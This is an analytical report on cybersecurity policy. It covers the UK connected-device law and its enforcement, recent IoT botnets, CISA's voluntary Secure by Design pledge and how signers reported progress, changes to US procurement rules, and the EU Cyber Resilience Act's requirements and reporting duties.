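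Copper Horse has continued its surveys since the law took effect. The share of makers with a way to report flaws reached 35.6 per cent in 2024 and 40.5 per cent in 2025, but this growth may not be a response to the law. The share had already been rising by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, and it rose by 4.5 points a year between 2022 and 2025. Copper Horse also added 68 makers to its list in 2025, of which only 16 had a way to report flaws. Without those 68, the 2025 share would have been 43 per cent.

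A narrower measure gives better evidence that the UK law has had an effect. Since 2020, Copper Horse has checked whether makers state when they will respond, which the law requires and makers might otherwise leave out. The share of makers that had a policy and gave this information more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21 per cent, and reached 27.7 per cent in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the law by name.

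Shoppers are better protected than these figures suggest, because popular brands do better than obscure ones. Panesar and colleagues looked at the makers of the most popular connected products at large shops. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a policy rose from 73 to 86 per cent in the UK, from 61 to 77 per cent elsewhere in Europe, and from 45 to 78 per cent in the United States, which has no equivalent federal law. Part of the American rise may come from a change in method, because the researchers counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025. Makers that sell worldwide tend to publish one policy for every country, so the UK law may have helped American shoppers too.

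A published policy is only a sign of how a maker treats security, and it doesn't show whether the maker's devices share a password. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Panesar and colleagues defend the measure as one of the few that outsiders can check, and compare a missing policy to a canary in a mine.

Makers that nobody can identify are the hardest to reach. On Walmart's website, Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another connected product whose brand appeared to sell only trousers. Amazon's UK site scored lowest of any shop in their 2025 check, with nine makers out of 15. This matters because DSIT reports that 88 per cent of the brands its researchers mapped were on sale through online marketplaces.

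### Enforcement in the UK

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which also regulates many other kinds of product, enforces the law. In the year to March 2026, it assessed more than 100 connected products and checked more than 200 makers' policies on reporting flaws, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It found some breaches and worked with the companies to correct them, but the report does not include the number of breaches or the duties broken. OPSS describes the year's work partly as "building evidence for future enforcement".

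OPSS also publishes its formal enforcement actions. Its lists for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 include notices about plywood, safety glass, toys and foaming soap, but none under the device law. OPSS does issue notices when it finds widespread failures. After inspecting 28 makers of toughened glass, it served nine notices banning the supply of certain products.

Advice may be the quickest way to fix a missing web page, and a regulator with a new law has good reason to start with it. But over two years, OPSS has given manufacturers little sign that ignoring the law will cost them £10 million. In August 2026 the government was collecting companies' views for an interim review of the law, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

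### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Device botnets have grown much larger since Mirai. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had taken over more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs on Security.

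Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets* reports that Kimwolf spread through compromised Android television boxes and "residential proxy" networks, which let paying customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. Attackers could use these networks to reach devices behind the home routers that would normally shield them, so Kimwolf did not depend on finding devices directly reachable from the internet.

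Other recent botnets exploit old software flaws as well as weak or default passwords. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports that FlyLegit looks for weak Telnet passwords, as Mirai did, and also uses a router flaw from 2018. It puts the botnet at about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September 2026. Another botnet, Masjesu, exploits unchanged default passwords and outdated software, according to MinterEllison.

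Evooo1Bot, which became active in July 2026, reuses Mirai's attack code and guesses passwords for SSH, a more modern remote-login service. It also exploits at least ten known flaws, so in many cases the owner's choice of password makes no difference. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) lists ten flaws with CVE numbers from 2007 to 2025. Six of them are command injections, which work like SQL injection but let an attacker run commands on the device's operating system.

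The security company Zscaler also found that command injection was the most common technique in the attacks on connected devices that it blocked for its customers between September 2025 and August 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that the oldest flaw in the data was 13 years old and affected Linksys routers. Mirai still accounted for 92.9 per cent of the distinct malware files. That figure reflects how many people have adapted Mirai's code, but not how many devices they infected or how they got in.

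None of these sources shows how many infections came from guessed passwords and how many from flaws. Zscaler counts attempts blocked on the networks of its customers, which are organisations, so its data may not reflect attacks on homes. Still, the evidence consistently suggests that attackers continue to guess passwords but no longer rely on doing so, and that a botnet could grow large without it.

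The number of DDoS attacks is also a poor test of the password laws, because it includes attacks that don't need a hijacked camera. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up 38 per cent, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). One type that doesn't need a hijacked camera, which bounces traffic off the internet's directory servers, was among the fastest-growing, up 215 per cent.

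### What a narrow rule can fix

A ban on shared passwords removes the weakness that Mirai first used, but only from devices made to comply with it. Suppose people replace a tenth of their devices each year. By December 2026, just over two and a half years after the UK duties took effect, about three-quarters of the devices in British homes would be older than the duties, even if every maker had complied from the first day. Most of the devices that attack British targets are probably abroad, and the UK law affects those only if makers change their products for every market.

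Governments could pass such a rule because it required only small, clearly defined changes from makers. DSIT found that industry representatives strongly supported a basic set of requirements and liked the plan to introduce a few at a time. The code and the European standard had also given makers several years' notice.

The rule is also easy to check. An inspector can buy two cameras of the same model and try the password from one on the other, then look on the maker's website for a contact and an update period. A government lawyer enforcing a general duty, such as California's "reasonable" security, might need to have experts study how a device works and then persuade a court that its maker should have done better. California made this easier for passwords by specifying what was sufficient.

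Even the password check can miss a flaw, because a camera with a unique password on its label may also have a hidden Telnet account that is the same on every unit. Finding that account takes a technical examination, and a regulator that assesses about 100 products a year could not examine every cheap camera on an online marketplace this way.

Command injection is even harder to rule out by inspection, because the mistake could be in any of hundreds of pages and functions. Makers would do better to use programming tools that keep text separate from commands, as Google does for databases, but a buyer or an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a maker has done so.

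The duty on updates is the weakest of the three, though it is the most relevant to the old routers that attackers now exploit. A maker complies if it promises a single year of updates and says so on its website, even though the router may stay in use for another ten years.

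## The United States' voluntary pledge for software makers

Parliament had passed a law that let the UK order device makers to stop using shared passwords. CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, had no comparable power over companies that sell software to businesses, so it asked them to make voluntary commitments. On 8 May 2024 it announced that 68 companies had signed its Secure by Design pledge, which turned parts of the 2023 joint guidance into seven goals to work towards over a year.

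### What the signers promised

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers software that organisations buy, whether they run it on their own machines or use it over the internet. It leaves out consumer products and connected devices, though their makers may report progress if they wish. The goals are:

- Multi-factor authentication (MFA): get more customers to use it, for example by switching it on by default or by reminding administrators who have left it off.
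- Default passwords: ship fewer products with a password that every copy shares, and move existing customers off such passwords.
- Weakness classes: choose at least one class, such as SQL injection, and reduce it across the company's products.
- Patches: get more customers to install them, for example through automatic updates.
- Reporting flaws: publish a policy that lets outsiders test the products, promises not to sue those who follow it in good faith, and allows them to publish what they find.
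- CVE records: state the weakness class and the affected product in every record. Publish records promptly, at least for serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already using.
- Evidence of intrusions: give customers the logs they need to investigate a break-in. A cloud provider might keep them for six months at no extra charge.

A signer promises to "make a good-faith effort to work towards the goals" during the year after it signs. If it makes measurable progress on a goal, it should publish how it did so. If it doesn't, CISA encourages it to tell the agency, and ideally the public, what went wrong. The company decides which products to start with and how to measure the results. A firm with 40 products could add automatic updates to one, publish a plan for the other 39, and report progress on patches.

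Outsiders can easily check some of the goals. Anyone can look for a policy on reporting flaws on a company's website or read CVE records. The MFA goal is much looser. CISA's examples of measurable progress include taking part in industry discussions about login standards and showing how these will help. A company could do that for a year without any more of its customers turning on MFA.

The pledge was worded loosely partly because software makers differ in how easily they can fix their products. A cloud provider can patch its own servers overnight, while a company whose software runs on customers' machines has to persuade each customer to install the patch. A fixed target that is trivial for the cloud provider might be impossible for the other company. CISA also needed companies to sign. Jack Cable, a senior adviser who helped run the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on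 secure-by-design pledge progress* that the goals had to be ambitious enough for the agency and also something companies "felt comfortable committing to".

### Signers and progress reports

The pledge gained about 30 signers a month at first, reaching 248 by November 2024. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), from a consultancy that helps buyers assess suppliers, reports 367 signers in July 2026, so growth since then had slowed to about six a month.

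Far fewer companies appear to have published reports. After six months, Cable knew of "maybe 15 or so" that showed concrete progress. In mid-2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to announcements from ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Beyond Identity, Chainguard, Citrix's parent Cloud Software Group, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft, Rubrik, Snowflake and Versasec. Most of the 248 companies that had signed by November 2024 still had time left, but the one-year period had ended for the original 68. Even if all ten came from that group, they would make up 15 per cent of it.

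That page omitted Okta and Sophos, which Bright Defense says had also described their progress, so at least twelve companies had published something. The true number is probably higher, although a company that had kept its promise had a good reason to send CISA a link.

The reports also vary in scope. Cloudflare's four posts cover faster updates to the core of its operating system, account security, audit logs and the reduction of weakness classes. Rubrik's entries are an announcement that it had adopted the pledge and a post about passkeys. One of Microsoft's entries is a notice in which the company tells customers to enable MFA by 15 October 2024. Sophos said in July 2025 that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully met every one. Its report is more useful than most because customers can see that there are gaps to ask about.

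### Changes credited to the pledge

Cable credited the pledge with "significant impacts across the internet ecosystem". He cited Microsoft's wider use of MFA, Google's improvements to secure coding, and a new requirement for automatic security updates for customers of Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other network equipment. Fortinet's change is a good example of the joint guidance in practice. Attackers often use flaws that already have patches, and automatic updates protect customers who never read the security notices.

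Microsoft also went beyond the pledge by committing to publish CVE records for all vulnerabilities in its cloud products. The pledge requires a record only if customers have to install a patch or attackers have used the flaw. Since Microsoft repairs its own cloud servers, customers might otherwise never learn that a flaw had existed.

It is unclear how many of these changes the pledge caused. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative six months before the pledge, Google had been building safer libraries for more than a decade, and Snowflake signed after criminals had stolen its customers' data. Cable attributed the impacts he saw to the pledge. He also made the more modest claim that it let companies make small improvements faster, which is plausible. CISA held regular technical meetings, each on one of the goals, where engineers, usually from two companies, described their work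 to about 150 people from other signers. Attendees were not allowed to attribute what they heard, so speakers could admit to problems. A public deadline may also have helped security teams win arguments over budgets. Showing that signing made a difference would require comparing the signers with similar companies that did not sign, and neither Cable nor the companies' reports offer such a comparison.

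### Objections and CISA's replies

The most obvious objection to the pledge is that a company can sign it, advertise that it has signed, and do nothing else. CISA states on its website that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

Cable replied that publicity would hold companies to their word. CISA would keep inactive companies on the list so that customers could see who had promised and failed to deliver. If a company had published nothing after a year, its absence from the progress page would make that "evident". But Okta and Sophos had reported progress and were also missing from the page, so customers could not tell from it whether a company had done nothing or CISA had not linked to its report.

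Cable said CISA should not be "both the convener and the arbiter", and that it planned to ask a civil-society organisation for an independent view. But in mid-2025 the progress page still linked only to the companies' own announcements. CISA also planned to make the pledge stricter in its second year by requiring signers to give up certain "bad practices", but Bright Defense's July 2026 account still describes the original seven goals.

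Many of the signers sell security products. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 names in late 2024, and the early alphabetical entries include Armis, AttackIQ, Bitdefender, Check Point and Checkmarx. Such companies benefit more from a public security pledge than a maker of payroll or hospital software would, so the number of signers exaggerates how far the principles have spread through the industry. Their signatures still have some value, because attackers often target security products, and an intruder who takes over a firewall is already inside the customer's defences.

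Flaws in signers' products also kept appearing in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The security firm Cyble found 11 vendors and projects that each had five or more flaws added in 2025. At least five of these belong to companies that had signed the pledge: Microsoft, Cisco, Fortinet, Google and Citrix. Microsoft had the most, with 39, up from 36 in 2024.

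CISA usually defends high CVE counts by saying that closer examination turns up more flaws. That defence does not apply to the KEV catalogue, which lists only flaws that attackers have used. But there are other reasons not to use the list to rank how well companies kept the pledge. Attackers prefer widely used products, so Microsoft would have many entries even if its code were better than average. Its share of each year's additions fell from about 19 per cent of the 185 in 2024 to 16 per cent of the 245 in 2025. SecurityWeek also reports that 94 of the 2025 additions were flaws disclosed in 2024 or earlier. One was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007, which a pledge made in 2024 could not have prevented.

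CISA has compared software today with cars in the 1960s. The agency argues that people had known for decades that cars needed seat belts and better brakes, but that change came only after campaigners such as Ralph Nader linked car design to road deaths. Congress responded in 1966 by making safety standards compulsory, so the comparison doesn't support the case for a voluntary pledge.

### The government as a buyer

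Governments can also pressure software makers without regulating the whole market, by refusing to buy from those that fall short. The US government began doing this before the pledge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, traces the policy to an order President Biden signed in May 2021. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded with a framework of secure development practices. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-22-18, telling agencies to obtain a signed statement from each supplier that it had developed its software in line with NIST's guidance. A second memorandum, M-23-16, updated the policy in 2023.

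CISA wrote a common form for these statements and set up a central repository to store them. The form put more pressure on suppliers than the pledge did, because a company that refused to sign could lose federal business, and one that signed falsely took a legal risk. However, suppliers still vouched for themselves, and the form covered how they worked, not how secure their products were. Microsoft, for example, had one of the industry's best-developed security processes in 2023, yet hackers exploited an old signing key that it had left in use.

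In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered CISA to check whether the forms were complete and told officials to propose contract rules requiring the forms. President Trump cancelled both instructions in June 2025. In an accompanying fact sheet, his administration criticized Biden's order for "micromanaging technical cybersecurity decisions" that individual agencies could make better.

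OMB withdrew the requirement itself on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), memorandum M-26-05, rescinded both earlier memoranda. Russell Vought, OMB's director, wrote that M-22-18 had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it kept agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs and failed to address insecure hardware. Each agency head now decides what assurance to ask for. Agencies may still use the common form, and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

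Vought's concern about compliance is reasonable, since filling in a form about working practices can take effort that would be better spent improving the code. But the memorandum gives no figures for the burden and no evidence that suppliers will put what they save into security, so the new policy is as unproven as the old one.

The change may not even reduce the paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that suppliers could face many different forms as agencies write their own, and notes that some agencies had already modified CISA's version. A company that sells to ten agencies might then have to check that it can keep ten different sets of promises. The change also gives buyers more work, the opposite of what the joint guidance intended. A small agency may have nobody who can question a supplier about its code and judge the answers, as specialists at a large department might.

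Private buyers have no common form either. CISA's Secure by Demand guidance encourages them to make security a condition of the contract. Bright Defense recommends asking a signer when it signed the pledge, which products its promise covers and what has changed since. The answers would be more useful than the signature, though a small customer may struggle to get them from a large supplier.

### The Software Safety Institute

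Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design programme, have left the agency. In *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, DiMolfetta (2026) credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge. On 9 November 2026 they launched the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit that depends on donations.

Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that the software industry rewards speed to market over customers' safety. AI tools are now finding large numbers of flaws, but Zabierek and Lord write that these come from "the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago". They accept that customers should install updates faster and follow hardening guides, but say this asks people to bear the consequences of defects they did not create.

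The institute plans to measure the state of software security, which could supply the independent evidence that the pledge lacks. It also wants to change the industry's market forces and policies, which goes beyond asking companies for promises. Its early work includes an audio documentary on why memory-safety flaws have persisted since 1996, when a hacker called Aleph One explained how to exploit them. It has also joined another institute in advising NIST on the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue built on CVE records. The two institutes argue that the database's main problem is that nobody is accountable for the quality of a record when it is created. They say software makers should be accountable, a responsibility that signers of the pledge had been asked to accept voluntarily.

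### The UK's code for business software

Britain regulates connected devices by law but has so far relied on a voluntary code for business software. The government published its Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025, with 14 principles covering design and development, the systems programmers use to build software, maintenance, and communication with customers. The code has no one-year term because it describes how a supplier should normally behave, whereas the pledge asks companies to improve from wherever they start. The code is also firmer on some points. For example, suppliers should give customers at least a year's notice before ending support for a product. Companies judge their own compliance, as they do under the pledge. The UK's device law also began as a voluntary code and became compulsory after most makers failed to follow it.

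### The Vulnerability Review of 2026

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025). *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) reports that the review was meant to record the situation before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread. The review found that most attacks in those years came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws, and that few depended on advanced techniques.

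CISA's analysts used the CWE numbers attached to vulnerabilities, which show the kind of mistake behind each one. They compared the KEV catalogue with a set of "stubborn weaknesses" identified by MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE list. Every year MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous weakness classes by how many CVE records fall into each class and how severe those flaws are. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) lists 15 classes that appeared in all five rankings from 2019 to 2023. They include SQL injection, cross-site scripting, use-after-free errors and passwords written into a program's code.

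Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5 per cent of KEV entries fall into "stubborn" classes, meaning weaknesses that keep returning to the rankings. It adds that three of today's ten most common weakness classes would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard MITRE published in 2007, meaning that a careful developer would not have made those mistakes. The two findings are easy to confuse, and *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) applies the 41.5 per cent figure to "unforgivable" weaknesses instead.

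Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, proposed five tests for such mistakes:

1. Many other developers have made the same mistake before.
2. Books and articles explain it.
3. It is obvious to anyone who thinks about possible attacks.
4. The simplest form of the attack works.
5. A tester could find it within five minutes.

A flaw is unforgivable if it meets the first two tests and at least two of the others. For example, a login page that breaks when a visitor types a single quotation mark as a username meets all five, because SQL injection was already well documented in 2007 and the quotation mark is the first thing a tester would try. Christey saw such flaws as a sign that a developer had disregarded security altogether. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later took up the idea in *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, which aims to reduce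 flaws that are trivial to find and keep recurring.

Christey's tests apply to individual flaws, however, while CISA's finding is about classes of flaws. A buffer overflow that anyone can trigger with a long row of the letter A is unforgivable. Another with the same CWE number may be forgivable if it appears only when a complicated input passes several sound checks. The finding therefore shows that the industry still commonly makes kinds of mistakes it has understood for 20 years, but not that three in ten of today's flaws are careless.

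The 41.5 per cent figure has several limits. Some classes are very broad. "Improper input validation", for example, could describe both the missing length check in a router's parser and many injection flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* warns that records sometimes carry an imprecise CWE number or lack the detail needed to assign one accurately, and that defenders detect some kinds of attack more easily than others. The catalogue is also incomplete. Gale (2026), in *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*, notes that VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to the catalogue.

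### What the review can say about the pledge

Help Net Security criticises the review for not explaining why years of voluntary pledges have "underdelivered". The review's figures could not have shown whether they had, mainly because of timing. According to Gale, the KEV catalogue grew from 1,185 entries in fiscal 2024 to 1,422 in fiscal 2025. If these are running totals since the catalogue's launch in 2021, as they appear to be, only 237 entries, or 17 per cent of the total, were added in fiscal 2025. The rest would date from before October 2024, when the pledge was less than five months old.

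Suppose that 41.5 per cent of the first 1,185 entries, or about 492, were in stubborn classes. Even if the pledge had worked so well that none of the 237 new entries were, the share would have fallen by only about seven percentage points, to 35 per cent (492/1,422). Many of the new entries must also concern code that companies wrote long before they signed. The figure combines signers with other companies, so worse results at the others could hide an improvement among signers.

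The review is better evidence about the problem the pledge set out to solve. If a few well-understood classes account for two-fifths of the flaws attackers are known to have used, a company that eliminates one of those classes prevents attacks as well as improving its code. The other three-fifths matter too. Gale lists missing authentication, where a program performs a critical task without checking who asked for it, among six weaknesses that CISA names as the main drivers of break-ins, but it is not one of MITRE's 15 stubborn classes.

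MITRE's data also expose a weakness in how CISA wrote the pledge. MITRE ranked the classes behind 182 vulnerabilities that entered the KEV catalogue between June 2024 and June 2025, and compared the result with its general ranking for 2025:

| Weakness class | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank in the general list |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 1 | 9 |
| Use-after-free | 2 | 7 |
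| Out-of-bounds write | 3 | 5 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 4 | 21 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 1 |
| SQL injection | not in the top 10 | 2 |

Attackers seem to favour flaws that let them run their own code on a machine, and command injection does that directly. The pledge lets each company choose which class of vulnerability to reduce, and its examples are SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory safety. A company could choose cross-site scripting and report real progress while leaving command injection in its products. CISA could fix this by asking each signer to start with the class that attackers have used most often against its customers.

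To test the pledge fairly, researchers could follow each signer's products, count the exploited flaws in code written after the company signed, sort them by weakness class, and compare the results with those of similar companies that never signed. Christey observed that a product's early flaws tend to be obvious ones in its main features, and that once its maker has dealt with the common types systematically, researchers find mainly rare flaws that take an expert to discover. If the pledge is working, signers' products should also reach that later stage sooner. Both tests depend on CVE records that name the weakness class accurately, so the pledge's goal on CVE records may prove useful even if the other six achieve little.

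## The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) makes security a condition for selling almost any connected device or program in the EU. It is much broader than the voluntary American pledge or the UK's device law, which imposes only three narrow duties. Makers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, but most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much safer the Act makes products.

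### What the Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. Baby monitors, firewalls, phone apps and microprocessors all qualify. The Act also covers free products such as apps whose makers earn money from users' personal data.

The Act covers online services only if a product needs them to perform one of its functions and the product's maker is responsible for their design. The server that lets people open a smart lock from work therefore counts as part of the lock. A service that people use only through a browser usually falls outside the Act, so the Act would probably not have applied to Snowflake's decision to leave multi-factor authentication optional. A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to medium-sized and large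 cloud companies, but it regulates how they manage their own risks, not how they configure what they sell. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own EU rules and also fall outside the Act.

Most of the duties fall on the maker, meaning the company that sells the product under its own name, even if another firm built it. An importer must check that the maker has assessed the product and prepared the documents, and must supply its own name and address with the product. A shop must check for the CE marking, the symbol a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. An importer or shop that sells the product under its own brand takes on all the maker's duties. These rules should make it harder to sell devices that nobody can trace to a company, like the brandless vehicle tracker on Walmart's website. Sellers outside the EU who post goods straight to buyers will still be hard to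 police.

### The essential requirements

Annex I of the Act lists what it calls essential requirements. A product must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", unless the maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Owners must be able to reset it to its original state. The product must also:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale
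- install security updates automatically, where that suits the product, unless the user opts out
- keep out unauthorised users and report possible break-ins
- protect data, for instance with "state of the art" encryption, and process only the data it needs
- have a limited attack surface
- contain measures that reduce the harm from a successful attack
- log relevant activity, unless the user opts out
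- let users permanently delete their data.

A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, so a manufacturer may still ship software with flaws that pose no realistic danger.

The requirements specify results and leave the methods to the maker. Annex I does not require memory-safe languages or parameterised queries. A router maker could write a new packet parser in C, add techniques that make memory errors harder to exploit, and argue that the risk was acceptable. The Act is therefore firmer about security by default than about ruling out whole classes of weakness. Lawmakers had reason not to name technologies, because a list of approved languages would soon be out of date, but their choice leaves the most effective design measures optional.

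The Act's flexible wording is useful for encryption because the meaning of "state of the art" can change without legislators amending the Act. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies could threaten the systems that protect sensitive information. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, suggests that the meaning of "state of the art" may change sooner than expected as a result.

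Annex I requires makers to supply security updates for free, except under some contracts for tailor-made products. It is less demanding on price than the 2023 joint guidance because it contains no general ban on charging extra for security features such as single sign-on.

### Risk assessment, support and repairs

Most of the product requirements apply only "where applicable". The maker decides which ones apply through a written risk assessment, which must consider how, where and for how long people are likely to use the product. If the maker thinks a requirement doesn't apply, it must explain why. For instance, a requirement to let users delete their data is irrelevant to a light sensor that stores none. This flexibility lets one law cover both toys and firewalls, but it also gives a maker some room to decide that an expensive requirement is irrelevant to its product.

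The maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. The UK's device law, by contrast, allows a maker to promise only one year of support.

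During the support period the maker has to test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and publish details of what it has fixed. Where it can, it should release security updates separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without accepting changes they don't want. It must also keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the components the product uses directly, and give researchers a way to report flaws. If it finds a flaw in somebody else's component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

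### Who checks the product

How a maker proves that it complies depends on the harm an insecure product could do:

| Category | Examples | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | most apps and devices | The maker assesses itself |
| Important, class I | password managers, browsers, operating systems, routers, security cameras | The maker may assess itself if it follows harmonised standards in full; otherwise it needs an outside assessment |
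| Important, class II | firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | Outside assessment or a suitable European certificate |
| Critical | smart cards, smart-meter gateways | A European certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise the same as class II |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European body such as ETSI writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards can therefore define "appropriate" security in terms an engineer can test. Most makers of class I products also depend on these standards to avoid paying for an outside assessment.

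The category depends on a product's core function. An accounting program doesn't become an "important" product just because it contains a small browser for displaying help pages.

### A password manager under the Act

Imagine a company of 12 people that makes a password manager. The app keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault on a laptop and copies the vault to the company's server, so that the customer's phone can use it too. To sell a new version in the EU from December 2027, the company would work through these steps:

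1. Scope. The app is a product with digital elements. The server comes under the Act too, because the app can't synchronise without it.
2. Risk assessment. The company considers a thief with the laptop, an intruder on the server, a fake website that tricks the app into filling in a password, and someone who tampers with an update.
3. Design and defaults. The app encrypts the vault before it leaves the laptop, locks itself after a few idle minutes, fills in passwords only at the exact web address, and installs updates automatically. The company might choose other measures, but has to show how they meet Annex I.
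4. Components. The company lists the outside code it uses, including an open-source encryption library, and checks that the library is sound.
5. Support. People keep passwords for many years, so the company could hardly justify a support period of less than five. It may repair only the latest version if customers can move to it free of charge and without buying new equipment.
6. Assessment. If a harmonised standard covers the app and the company follows it in full, the company can assess itself. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a national government, which examines the documents and tests a specimen of the product.
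7. Declaration. The company signs a declaration of conformity, displays the CE marking on it or on its website, and keeps the documents for at least ten years.

The third step protects customers the most, and it is also the step on which two honest companies could differ most. A detailed standard would reduce that difference.

### Reporting attacks

The company's reporting duties began in September 2026, well before the rest of this process. If it learns that criminals are using a flaw in its app, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, such as an intruder planting malicious code in an update, the final report is due within one month of the fuller notification. The company must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves.

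These duties apply to products already on sale, but makers don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September, as Stanislavova notes from the Commission's guidance. Makers submit reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says a company's main location usually determines which team it should choose.

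The website opened on time. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it was available only in English and that companies' software could not submit reports, so somebody had to type each one into a form. A company that chooses the wrong national team may have to submit its report again, which is a nuisance for a small firm with a day to respond. The unofficial CRA guide cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA released the user manual only the day before the launch and that promised tutorial videos had not appeared.

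Before the launch, the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, objected that the platform had no user guide and allowed only two accounts per organisation. By launch, ENISA had added a manual and allowed each maker one main representative and up to 20 others. A representative awaiting approval can file up to 20 notifications, so a company doesn't miss its deadline while a national team checks its identity. Ireland accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

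Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of reports makers have filed. When they do, the count will be as hard to interpret as a CVE count, because makers report only the attacks they know about. Outsiders could alert makers to other attacks by reporting them to the authorities, who must then inform the maker, but the platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports.

A central collection of actively exploited flaws, some of them unpatched, is also a tempting target. Under the Act, authorities may share details of unpatched flaws only with those who need them, and a national team may delay passing on a report if wider circulation would be dangerous. Such delays protect the information but leave other countries less prepared. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on how well the platform works, including the effect of any delays.

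### Preparations for December 2027

Standards are behind the original timetable. *Getting ready for the CRA from compliance to confidence* (Fohrenbach, 2026), a Commission presentation from April, gave an October 2026 deadline for standards on particular types of important and critical products. On 13 August ETSI released 17 drafts for comment, covering products such as operating systems, routers, firewalls and connected toys. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reported that ETSI expected to finish them by December.

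A finished standard gives makers the legal presumption only after the Commission has accepted it and published the reference. A company designing a class I product now may have to work from a draft or book an outside assessment that proves unnecessary. The general standards, which cover areas such as risk management and vulnerability handling, were also still in progress in June. The Commission plans to request further standards for ordinary products, according to its minutes of that month's meeting with industry and other experts, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (European Commission, 2026).

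Late standards would increase demand for notified bodies just as governments are authorising the first of them. Governments are supposed to aim to have enough across the EU by 11 December 2026. At the June meeting, some participants expected strong competition for assessors' time, partly because makers of ordinary products may want an outside assessment they don't need. The Commission was looking for ways to accredit assessors before the standards were ready.

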